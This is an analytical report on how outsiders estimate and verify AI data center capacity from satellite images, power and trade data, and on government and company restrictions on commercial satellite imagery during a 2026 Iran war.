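The comparison with Colossus 2 is much firmer. The Colossus 2 power figure below comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

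| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 ÷ Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | about 14 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,160 | 2.4 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity but less than six times its electrical power, because its chips do more computation per unit of electricity. An analyst who measured only power would greatly understate the gap in computing capacity. Even at the top of the estimated range for Horinger, Colossus 2 would have about eight times its capacity. Epoch AI projects that in early 2028 Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 3.7 million.

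Horinger's rank within China is less certain. Cottier and Bye think only two of the leading Chinese sites they reviewed, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Epoch AI's June table listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Either Epoch AI has since lowered that figure or Zhangbei also ranks above Horinger.

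Epoch AI's $6.4 billion cost estimate for Horinger deserves less weight than the power estimate. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site, regardless of the chips used there, and Huawei may pay quite different prices from an American company buying from Nvidia.

### Checking announcements and permits

Satellite images can also show whether a company is building what it has announced. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists used them to check this for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's methods, but its comparison with the company's statements doesn't depend on those methods.

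In October 2024 Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data center company, announced a 100 MW facility at Ajman with 20 data halls. It said work had begun, and a free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and later images suggest that the steel frame was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but in the usual sense of the term, its statement was about four months early.

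The opening date also slipped. Khazna first promised that the center would be operating within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the "initial project phase", which fits the images much better. An estimate of the Emirates' computing capacity based on the first announcement would have included the center's 100 MW more than a year too soon.

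Images had a more direct effect in Memphis, Tennessee, where Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX) built the first Colossus data center and powered it partly with gas turbines. According to the federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially arranged flight showed 35, which the federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

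The excess was first spotted from an aircraft, but the federation points out that it could also have been seen in a satellite image. The count had consequences because a public authority had set a limit and residents could complain to that authority.

The federation also used images to estimate Colossus's electricity supply. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 MW, and the federation inferred that a similar-sized one nearby could supply about the same amount. In May 2025 the utility said it was providing 150 MW through two existing substations and building another for a further 150 MW, which supported the federation's estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the right answer but is too wide to show, for example, whether a company had exceeded a power limit by 20%.

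### How much of the world's AI compute is in the database

Epoch AI measures its coverage by comparing the capacity of the sites it tracks with its estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. At launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 60 sites and a share of roughly 27% in July 2026. By September, coverage had reached 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

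On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many chips exist, so better estimates for individual sites would only partly narrow it.

The missing sites are also unlikely to resemble the ones in the database. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later. Data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the total. Most of the sites in the database are American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to reduce the imbalance. Only three of the sites in July were in China, partly because of where Epoch AI had looked and what documents it could find. Adding up the sites in each country would therefore exaggerate the American lead.

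Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how much computing capacity in China is missing from the count. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, about eight times the capacity of Horinger, which runs on Huawei chips. A full count would require finding the buildings where the smuggled chips are running.

### Heim and Pilz's objection

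In late 2024, before Epoch AI's database existed, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is hard to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from an image.

Epoch AI's results weaken the point about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. An estimate with a 40% error would be too imprecise for checking compliance with a strict limit, but it is good enough to show that Colossus 2 is far bigger than Horinger. However, the model estimates how much power a site can use. Actual consumption is harder to judge, and even at Horinger Epoch AI had to use an occupancy rate from the surrounding area.

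Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips. No image of Horinger showed an Ascend 910C. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from sales estimates and the number of chips from the type, so the images would not have revealed the mistake if Huawei had installed different chips there. The federation suggests that pictures taken before the roof is built might show how many rows of racks a company plans to install. That could improve estimates of the number of racks, though the racks could still hold different chips.

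It also remains difficult to tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, although cooling may help separate data centers from other industrial buildings. At Horinger, the density of the cooling equipment helped, but Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents describing servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

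Thermal images alone don't show whether a site is an AI data center or a bitcoin mine, because both give off heat. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of warm cooling systems and substations at a data center in Rockdale, Texas, owned by a bitcoin-mining company. In March 2026, SatVu launched a replacement for its failed satellite, so analysts may soon have more thermal images.

The objection is strongest when nobody knows where to look. According to the federation's study, analysts probably could not find even large data centers from scratch, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI nearly always starts with a news report, document or rumor. Small sites are even harder to find. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about one megawatt, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses among the many ordinary buildings with similar loads.

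## What outside observers cannot see of an AI program

Any danger from an AI data center comes from what a particular model can do and who uses it, and satellite images can't show either. A data center has many uses, and Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites in its database to experiment on AI models, train them or deploy them. A missile silo, by contrast, has one military use, so an analyst who finds one already knows roughly what threat it poses. The main open questions about China's new silos are how many contain missiles and how many warheads each missile carries.

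### From the building to the danger

| Link | What outsiders can often observe | What they must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Buildings, cooling equipment, substations, dates of construction | Whether a small or ordinary-looking site is for AI |
| Chips | Some sales, shipments and company statements | The type and number in a particular building |
| User | The owner and any announced tenants | Who is using the chips, and what share of them |
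| Training run | Signs that the building is operating | Whether the chips are training a model, and how large a one |
| Model's abilities | The behavior of released models | The abilities of unreleased ones |
| Deployment | Public products and some government tenders | Secret military or intelligence uses |

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. Even when a company owns the site, it can be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data center in Omaha has a capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents and names four types of Google chip there, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". If a government rented part of a commercial campus for a secret program, the campus would probably look the same from above.

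The number of chips sets an upper limit on a training run. If all the chips at Omaha worked on one model for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, they would perform about

199,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is roughly 100 times the amount that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give for the most powerful models of 2024. But there is no lower limit, because the same chips could spend the 90 days answering customers' questions or running thousands of small experiments, and the cooling fans would run in either case. Power meter readings might reveal more. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites research that distinguished training from other AI work by how its power use varied over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About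 AI Development* expresses more doubt that this would work against a well-resourced state that wanted to disguise its activity. Outside analysts also seldom have the meter readings.

Better algorithms make it harder to judge a model's abilities from the size of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. It also estimates that chips perform 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year, so a training run that needs 100 megawatts (MW) today would need about 21 MW in a year and 4 MW in two years. Size would still help to show who is ahead, because the developers with the most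 chips can use the better algorithms too, but it would be a poor guide to whether a smaller program had passed a fixed level of danger.

Deployment is even harder to observe, because a trained model is a set of files that people can copy. An inspector would have to know about every copy to monitor its use fully. A drone can also look the same before and after a software update. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political challenges.

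Purchasing records offer a partial view. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show the military buying advanced American chips and AI models trained on American chips or distilled from American models (trained to imitate their answers). They are good evidence of what the military wants but weaker evidence of what soldiers use. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in a public tender.

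### Tests, papers, hiring and electricity

Testing a released model gives outsiders their most direct evidence of what a program can do. Anyone with access can give the model problems in fields such as programming or biology and compare its answers with those of other models. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure is harder to interpret because a different prompt or better tools might have produced the right answer, or the developer may have trained the public version to refuse.

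Outsiders can't run these tests on an unreleased model because they can't send it questions. Its developer may use it for research, or share it with a government, long before announcing it. If a country had a secret lead, it would be in unreleased models, so a comparison of public models may miss the gap that matters most to a rival. Official access would only partly solve the problem. A foreign tester would need proof that the model under test was the one in use, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of testing is still at an early stage.

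Research papers used to fill in some of the missing detail. In 2020 OpenAI published the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power, data and design affect a model's abilities. This openness has since lapsed, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to return to it. A company that stops publishing may have made a discovery, or it may just be protecting ordinary trade secrets.

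Hiring provides weaker clues. Job advertisements can show which skills a developer wants, and a group of researchers who leave for an unnamed employer may be starting something new. *How to Catch a GPU* reviews eight proposals for AI agreements, only two of which include monitoring where researchers work. Neither a job advertisement nor a list of employees would show whether the project had succeeded.

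Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites than satellite images can. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Chips used for training also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared electricity flows at different points in its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut annual theft by more than 80%.

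But this method needs the utility's data, and Parshall's plan also needs inspectors. If a cluster shares a meter with a larger customer, the meter readings alone won't identify it. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, checking the possible hosts in the United States would take about as many visits as the country's workplace safety inspections, roughly 30,000 a year. A government could carry out these checks on its own territory, but a foreign research group has no access to the data and no right to enter the buildings.

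### What three studies leave to inspectors and chips

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Five don't need the suspected state's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Wasil and colleagues call these "national technical means", using the term more broadly than the nuclear treaties do. Private groups can use only some of these methods. They can buy satellite images and shipping records, but the energy monitoring described may involve stealing data from the grid, and the financial monitoring relies on reports from banks.

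Wasil and colleagues think the five methods could plausibly detect large AI facilities and unusual patterns of imports or power use. They expect much less success against deliberate concealment or violations that involve only software, such as an illegal training run at a known data center. To detect these, they propose inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, as well as chips that report their location or signal a forbidden use. Some inspections would also require chips that keep a log of past activity for inspectors to read.

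Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more skeptical of searching for buildings and recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the chips, while more than 80% of data centers' electricity goes to other kinds of computing. Under this plan, inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Future chips could instead be roughly located by how quickly they responded to signals from servers around the world.

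An observer who knew where the chips were still wouldn't know what they were being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rerun part of a data center's declared work, or limit the flow of data between groups of chips so that the groups could be used to serve users but not to train a large model together. They say most of these methods need years of development.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into smaller tasks: checking that declared work follows the rules, accounting for all the work at known data centers, and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. They propose six largely independent "layers" of checks:

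- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to the six. That seems right for tasks involving known data centers, since a photograph can't show what code a chip is running. Images should be more useful for finding hidden sites. Even a system in which chips blocked forbidden work would first require someone to locate the chip factories and perhaps the older data centers, and Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to help.

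The chip-based checks also have serious weaknesses. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in certain security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Baker and colleagues think that without major further work, a state could probably get around checks built into its chips. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes people for talking.

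The studies agree on the limits of satellites, but they are not entirely independent of each other. Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions, and Scher and Thiergart cite both groups. All three studies rely mainly on published research and expert interviews, because no one has been able to try the methods under an AI agreement.

### Computing that is small, scattered or shared

Developers have usually trained large models in one or a few data centers, where chips can exchange data quickly. Newer methods let distant groups of chips train the same model while communicating less often. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes research from Google DeepMind that cut the required data flow by a factor of about 100. He argues that such methods undermine policies that rely on watching large data centers.

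Spreading a training run across many sites could make it much harder to detect by satellite. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s. In one place, the chips would probably attract attention. If they were spread over 20 sites, each group of 5,000 would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Even if spreading them out cost 30% more, a determined government could afford it. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the evidence for training over slow connections came from small experiments, although Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers with fast links.

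A developer could also try to avoid regulation by splitting or altering the work it runs on rented chips. Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this that relies on what cloud providers can see of their customers' activity. An outside observer doesn't have that information and would see a large commercial data center with a legitimate reason to exist.

### How large a hidden project could grow

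*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect a data center above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide it. This threshold is based on one researcher's test of classification software. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

The test is better evidence that software can recognize a large data center than that analysts can find one in an unfamiliar country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find one without a lead. A site somewhat above 10 MW might go unnoticed for some time even if no one tried to hide it.

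If the owner tries to hide the site, *How to Catch a GPU* says that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. It also gives a rough ceiling, on the order of a million, for the number of chips unaccounted for worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and researchers could probably trace much of the remainder.

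A single project with a million chips would be about as large as Colossus 2, but the untraced chips probably have many different owners, so one hidden project is unlikely to have them all. A million isn't a firm upper limit, though, because a known owner could keep chips at an unknown site. The figure is in the same range as Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025.

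*Additional research for Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much AI compute China could hide under an agreement. Its scenario assumes that the United States and China jointly control AI chips, that the United States enforces the deal competently, and that China begins diverting chips a year beforehand. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so this would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

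Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the estimate as 98.5% of existing chips found and 1.5% possibly hidden, and adds that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's writer contributed to the scenario, so this summary is not independent confirmation. Most of the tracing would depend on customer records from chip companies, with auditors in the factories to watch where new chips went, and outside analysts have neither. Without them, the ceiling of a million untraced chips is about 5% of the 2026 total, over three times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures come from different methods and years, but it makes sense that records and auditors would make chips harder to hide.

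An open national project could be far larger than a hidden one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated in 2025 that the United States could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, using 7.4 gigawatts of power. A hidden project with one million H100-equivalents would have less than 4% of that computing capacity. Outside monitoring can therefore make a secret project of the largest scale very unlikely, but it offers much less reassurance if a dangerous model needs only a small fraction of the leading program's chips.

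### When several weak clues fail together

Several methods that often fail separately can do much better together, provided they fail for different reasons. As an illustration, suppose that satellite images, trade records and reports from staff each have a 40% chance of exposing a hidden project. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 78%.

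If three methods each have a 40% chance of detecting a hidden project and work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is about 78%. If they always fail for the same reason, the combined chance is still 40%. The actual chance will usually be in between. For example, if the three methods succeeded or failed together for half of all hidden projects and were independent for the other half, the overall chance would be about 59%.

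Different methods of monitoring AI programs can easily fail for the same reason. A small site has less cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph, uses less power and employs fewer people who might talk. Analysts may also need the same initial lead before using satellite images, permits or power estimates, so if nobody mentions a site, they may use none of the three.

More sources also produce more false alarms. Suppose, again for illustration, that each method wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. If the methods are independent and any one alert is enough to raise suspicion, they will flag about 14% of innocent sites. Requiring two alerts would reduce this to 0.7%, but would also reduce the chance of finding a real project from 78% to 35%. The higher rate of false alarms is tolerable when an analyst is deciding where to look next, but not when a government is about to accuse a rival.

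The most useful source to add is one that doesn't share the weaknesses of the others. Trade records can complement satellite images in this way, because a large purchase of chips can leave much the same paperwork whether the buyer installs them in one building or twenty.

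## How governments and companies restrict access to the images

Independent monitors can work without the consent of the state they watch, but they need companies willing to sell images and governments that allow the sales. The two major American sellers, Planet and Vantor, restricted images of the Middle East in 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst who buys from several American companies can lose access to all their images at once, because the US government licenses the companies and is a major customer.

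### Licenses and shutter control

Since 1992, every American company that operates a commercial imaging satellite has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licenses let the government order companies to stop taking or releasing images of an area, a power called shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains why this power is hard to challenge as censorship. The government gives the order to a satellite company rather than a news publisher, so the constitutional protection of the press mostly doesn't apply.

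The US government has never formally used shutter control, and in 2020 it narrowed the power. The new rules sort satellites into three tiers by whether customers can get similar images elsewhere. If companies outside American control already sell comparable images, a satellite goes into the lowest tier and is exempt from shutter control. The reasoning is that restricting an American company achieves little if a foreign one will sell the same picture. For other satellites, an order must be limited to the "smallest area" and "the shortest period necessary."

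### The special limit on images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those readily available from companies in other countries. For more than two decades, US regulators set the limit at two meters per pixel and also applied it to Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

By the early 2010s, French satellites were producing images of the same places with half-meter pixels, so the limit no longer matched the law's test. Oxford researchers Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini pointed this out in 2018, and the United States reduced the limit to 40 centimeters in 2020. An object six meters across, such as a Chinese silo lid, is three pixels wide at the old limit and 15 at the new one.

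The change helped outsiders monitor a nuclear program that Israel has never officially acknowledged. In February 2021 the Associated Press published Planet images of a large excavation next to the reactor near Dimona. Under the old limit, an American company could have sold an image of the pit at two-meter resolution, but that image would have shown much less of the work inside.

Since then, the companies' own restrictions have mattered more than the legal limit. Planet delayed its images of Gaza by 30 days during the war that began in October 2023, according to AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026).

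### Buying the images, or asking for them to be withheld

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon kept high-resolution images of the country off the market by buying all the available time over it on Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could take them. To do the same today, the Pentagon would have to make deals with many companies in several countries, and a Chinese company might well refuse.

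The U.S. government can now get much the same result by asking. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that satellite companies have no duty to release their images promptly, and they have good reason to keep officials happy. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger says the government is the companies' biggest customer. Defense and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some operators' revenue, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026). At Planet, defense and intelligence work grew by more than 50% last year, faster than any other part of the business.

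A request also avoids the 2020 rule that limits formal orders to the smallest area and shortest period possible. A company that agrees voluntarily can withhold as much imagery as it likes for as long as it likes.

In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States suspended the country's access to unclassified images that the US government buys from private companies. Ukraine was getting the images through a US government account, so the United States could cut off access without using shutter control. Maxar (now Vantor) had restored the service by March 12. CJR reports that other governments then became more interested in owning satellites.

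### The Iran war restrictions by date

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Over the next few days, news organizations used commercial images to report on damage to American bases, often before the Pentagon had given details, and to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Their reports indicated that the missile was probably American, and a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

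On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. The following week it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that Planet told customers about the extension on March 9, while CJR gives the date as March 11. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but had made the decision itself.

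On April 4 Planet changed the delay to an indefinite hold, and this time it said the US government had requested the restriction. Planet told its customers that the request went to all satellite image providers. It withheld images going back to March 9 and expected to continue until the war ended, but it would consider case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Shakil (2026) reports in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Vantor denied having been contacted. Vantor was already limiting who could order new images or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces were operating, under what it called its own policy.

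The two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile unless the government left one of its largest suppliers out of its request. It may have done so because Vantor's existing policy made a request unnecessary. Either way, customers had trouble buying recent images from both companies.

In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but some restrictions continued. On October 6, the American image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in a notice, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that for six months there had been zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images, including some in Europe and North America. It said the zones had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased.

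Several reports in November and early December summarized the opinion video that Ballinger and Toombs published on November 11. The video mostly looks back over the year, but the reports gave the impression that new restrictions had begun. For example, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described "new pressures" on the companies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) adds that Planet had partly restored access by the time Militarnyi prepared the report. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), from December 2, repeats the story in the present tense but doesn't describe a new hold.

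As of early December 2026, Planet therefore seems to be selling some images of the region again, with some restrictions still in place and no second general hold. Neither company has published a full map of what it withholds, so a customer may have to try to order an image to find out whether it is available.

Congress may make such restrictions more formal. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would stop satellite companies with government contracts from releasing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security." Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concludes that the companies would effectively lose the ability to regulate themselves. Militarnyi reports that the committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the companies.

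### Would a delay have protected the troops?

Officials feared that Iran would use commercial images to find and attack American forces. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a Kuwaiti port in the first days of the war. But as of May, CJR had found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company.

Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it had acquired in 2024. Several news organizations reported that it was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. On May 8 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. One had built and launched the 2024 satellite, and another, MizarVision, had published images of American military activity. In September SatNews published *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026).

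This evidence makes the targeting threat more credible, because it suggests that Iran wanted satellite images and knew how to use them. But it also means that withholding American images took away only part of Iran's supply. That part could still have mattered, since Planet photographs most places every day and Iran's own satellite could not.

Sam Lair of the James Martin Center accepted that adversaries shouldn't be able to use commercial images for targeting, but told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the problem. He is mostly right, because a mobile air defense battery or a parked aircraft has probably moved after two weeks. A delay, however long, wouldn't hide hangars or fuel tanks, because Iran could find those in images from before the war.

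The best argument for a longer delay is that images can help an attacker assess damage even weeks after a strike. If Iran hit a radar that would take two months to repair, its commanders could use a two-week-old image to decide whether to attack again, and perhaps to correct their aim. A delay of several months would remove most of this risk, and officials could set different delays for bases and for the rest of the region. Withholding every new image of a whole region indefinitely is much harder to justify on military grounds.

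Lair guessed that the real reason was embarrassment over what the images had revealed, and Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, suspected something similar. Some of the circumstances fit that explanation. The restrictions followed reports about the school and the bases, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen." Abdel-Ghani notes that the restrictions also covered areas such as Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces were not officially stationed. But Planet had said from the start that it wanted to protect allies and civilians too, so the wide area doesn't prove that embarrassment was the motive.

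Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the restrictions were "business as usual," except that the public now knew about them. CJR still described their scale and duration as unprecedented.

Even a short delay hinders journalists. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says outside checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, says a two-week delay mainly reduces how certain his team can be early on. His comments appear in an article that GIJN republished from the journalism site Storybench.

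A two-week delay would hardly affect the monitoring of slower projects such as silo fields, but under an indefinite hold analysts can miss whole stages of construction. In early March Vantor was still publishing evidence of rebuilding at Iranian nuclear and missile sites, but its occasional releases from the region stopped within days. This left outsiders with fewer images of Iran's nuclear sites when they had unusually strong reason to want them.

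### Checking Iran's images against Europe's

The Washington Post got around the hold by using images from Iranian state-linked media, which said they showed successful strikes on bases used by American forces. According to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, the reporters worked out the location of 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against images from Sentinel-2, part of the European Union's free Copernicus program. They also laid the Iranian images over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get, to compare each site before and after the strikes.

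The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's release, and the reporters found them in a separate search of older Planet images.

The result is good evidence of extensive damage, because Iran had no control over the European satellite, Sentinel-2. It is less reliable for small objects, because Sentinel-2's images are sharp enough to confirm that a warehouse burned down but often too coarse to confirm that a vehicle was hit. The reporters could not check 19 of the 128 images (about 15%) this way.

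Iran also chose which pictures to publish and had a strong incentive to pick successful strikes, so the count can't show how often Iranian weapons missed. The ten extra structures suggest that Iran left out some hits too, so the total is probably too low. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said newer Planet images would have made the work more precise and removed any doubt that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

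### Other suppliers

Copernicus was the most useful replacement for many investigators because its images are free and cover most of the world. Reuters used several of its satellites to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Iran's main oil terminal. Bellingcat used the program's radar satellite, Sentinel-1, to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Neither task needed much detail, but Abdel-Ghani reports that without sharp images, researchers in Gaza struggle to tell what kind of building has been destroyed or what weapon hit it.

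Airbus sells sharp images from French satellites for a few hundred dollars each, and New Lines Magazine bought some to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. Buying individual images works well for an analyst who already knows where to look, but it's a poor substitute for Planet's near-daily coverage when the analyst is still searching for a site, as Eveleth's discovery of the silos at Yumen showed.

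European companies are also subject to government controls. Kelevitch writes that in July, European export controls delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. An analyst who switches from an American supplier to a European one may therefore face the same restriction a little later.

Radar companies have similar ties to governments. Iceye, a Finnish company, has announced a satellite designed to produce radar images at a resolution of 11 centimeters (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*). Space42, in the United Arab Emirates, has five radar satellites that Iceye helped build and that can already produce images at 25 centimeters. The US government can't directly cut off access to either company's images. But Iceye is subject to European export controls, and the Emirates took part in the war, so neither source is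 fully independent of the governments involved.

Chinese companies are the least likely to cooperate with Washington. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese companies quickly offered them. If so, the American hold on sales did more to keep images from Western journalists than from Iran. But American researchers generally can't buy from a company under US sanctions, and other Chinese suppliers could refuse to sell images of China's own silos.

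Greer helped found Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. The nonprofit would refuse any funding that gave a government influence over it, and it is looking for a country outside American control to license the satellite. It also has to raise the money and find a way to keep the images from people who would misuse them. Even if it succeeds, one satellite can't match the coverage of Planet's fleet of more than 200.

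Access to free American images may also become less secure. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next Landsat satellite and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over the program. CJR reports that researchers worry this would expose Landsat to the same pressures as Planet.

### What a hold would do to monitoring of AI sites

The 2026 restrictions were about the war and military bases, but they also covered at least one AI project. Planet's March delay applied to the Gulf states, including the data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the Federation of American Scientists had been comparing with its builder's announcements. If the April hold covered the same area, anyone following Ajman with Planet's images would have had none from March 9 until about July. A four-month gap is tolerable for a building that takes two years to construct, but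 it could hide a missed deadline.

Companies can also withhold images of places inside the United States. Рудич lists Edwards Air Force Base in California among the places with missing images, and Apollo Mapping's notice mentions North America. AFP reports that Vantor has long declined to distribute images of American bases, so the gap at Edwards may be unrelated to the war. The House bill could cover images of data centers, depending on how officials defined "sensitive imagery", and they might well include images of a data center that ran AI for the military.

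Such a hold would remove much of the evidence behind Epoch AI's power estimates, which often rely on counting cooling fans. Even the large fans at Google's Omaha data center would each fill only about a quarter of a pixel in the free Sentinel-2 images. Those images would still show land clearing and new buildings, so analysts could date the construction, but they would find it much harder to estimate how much computing equipment it was for.

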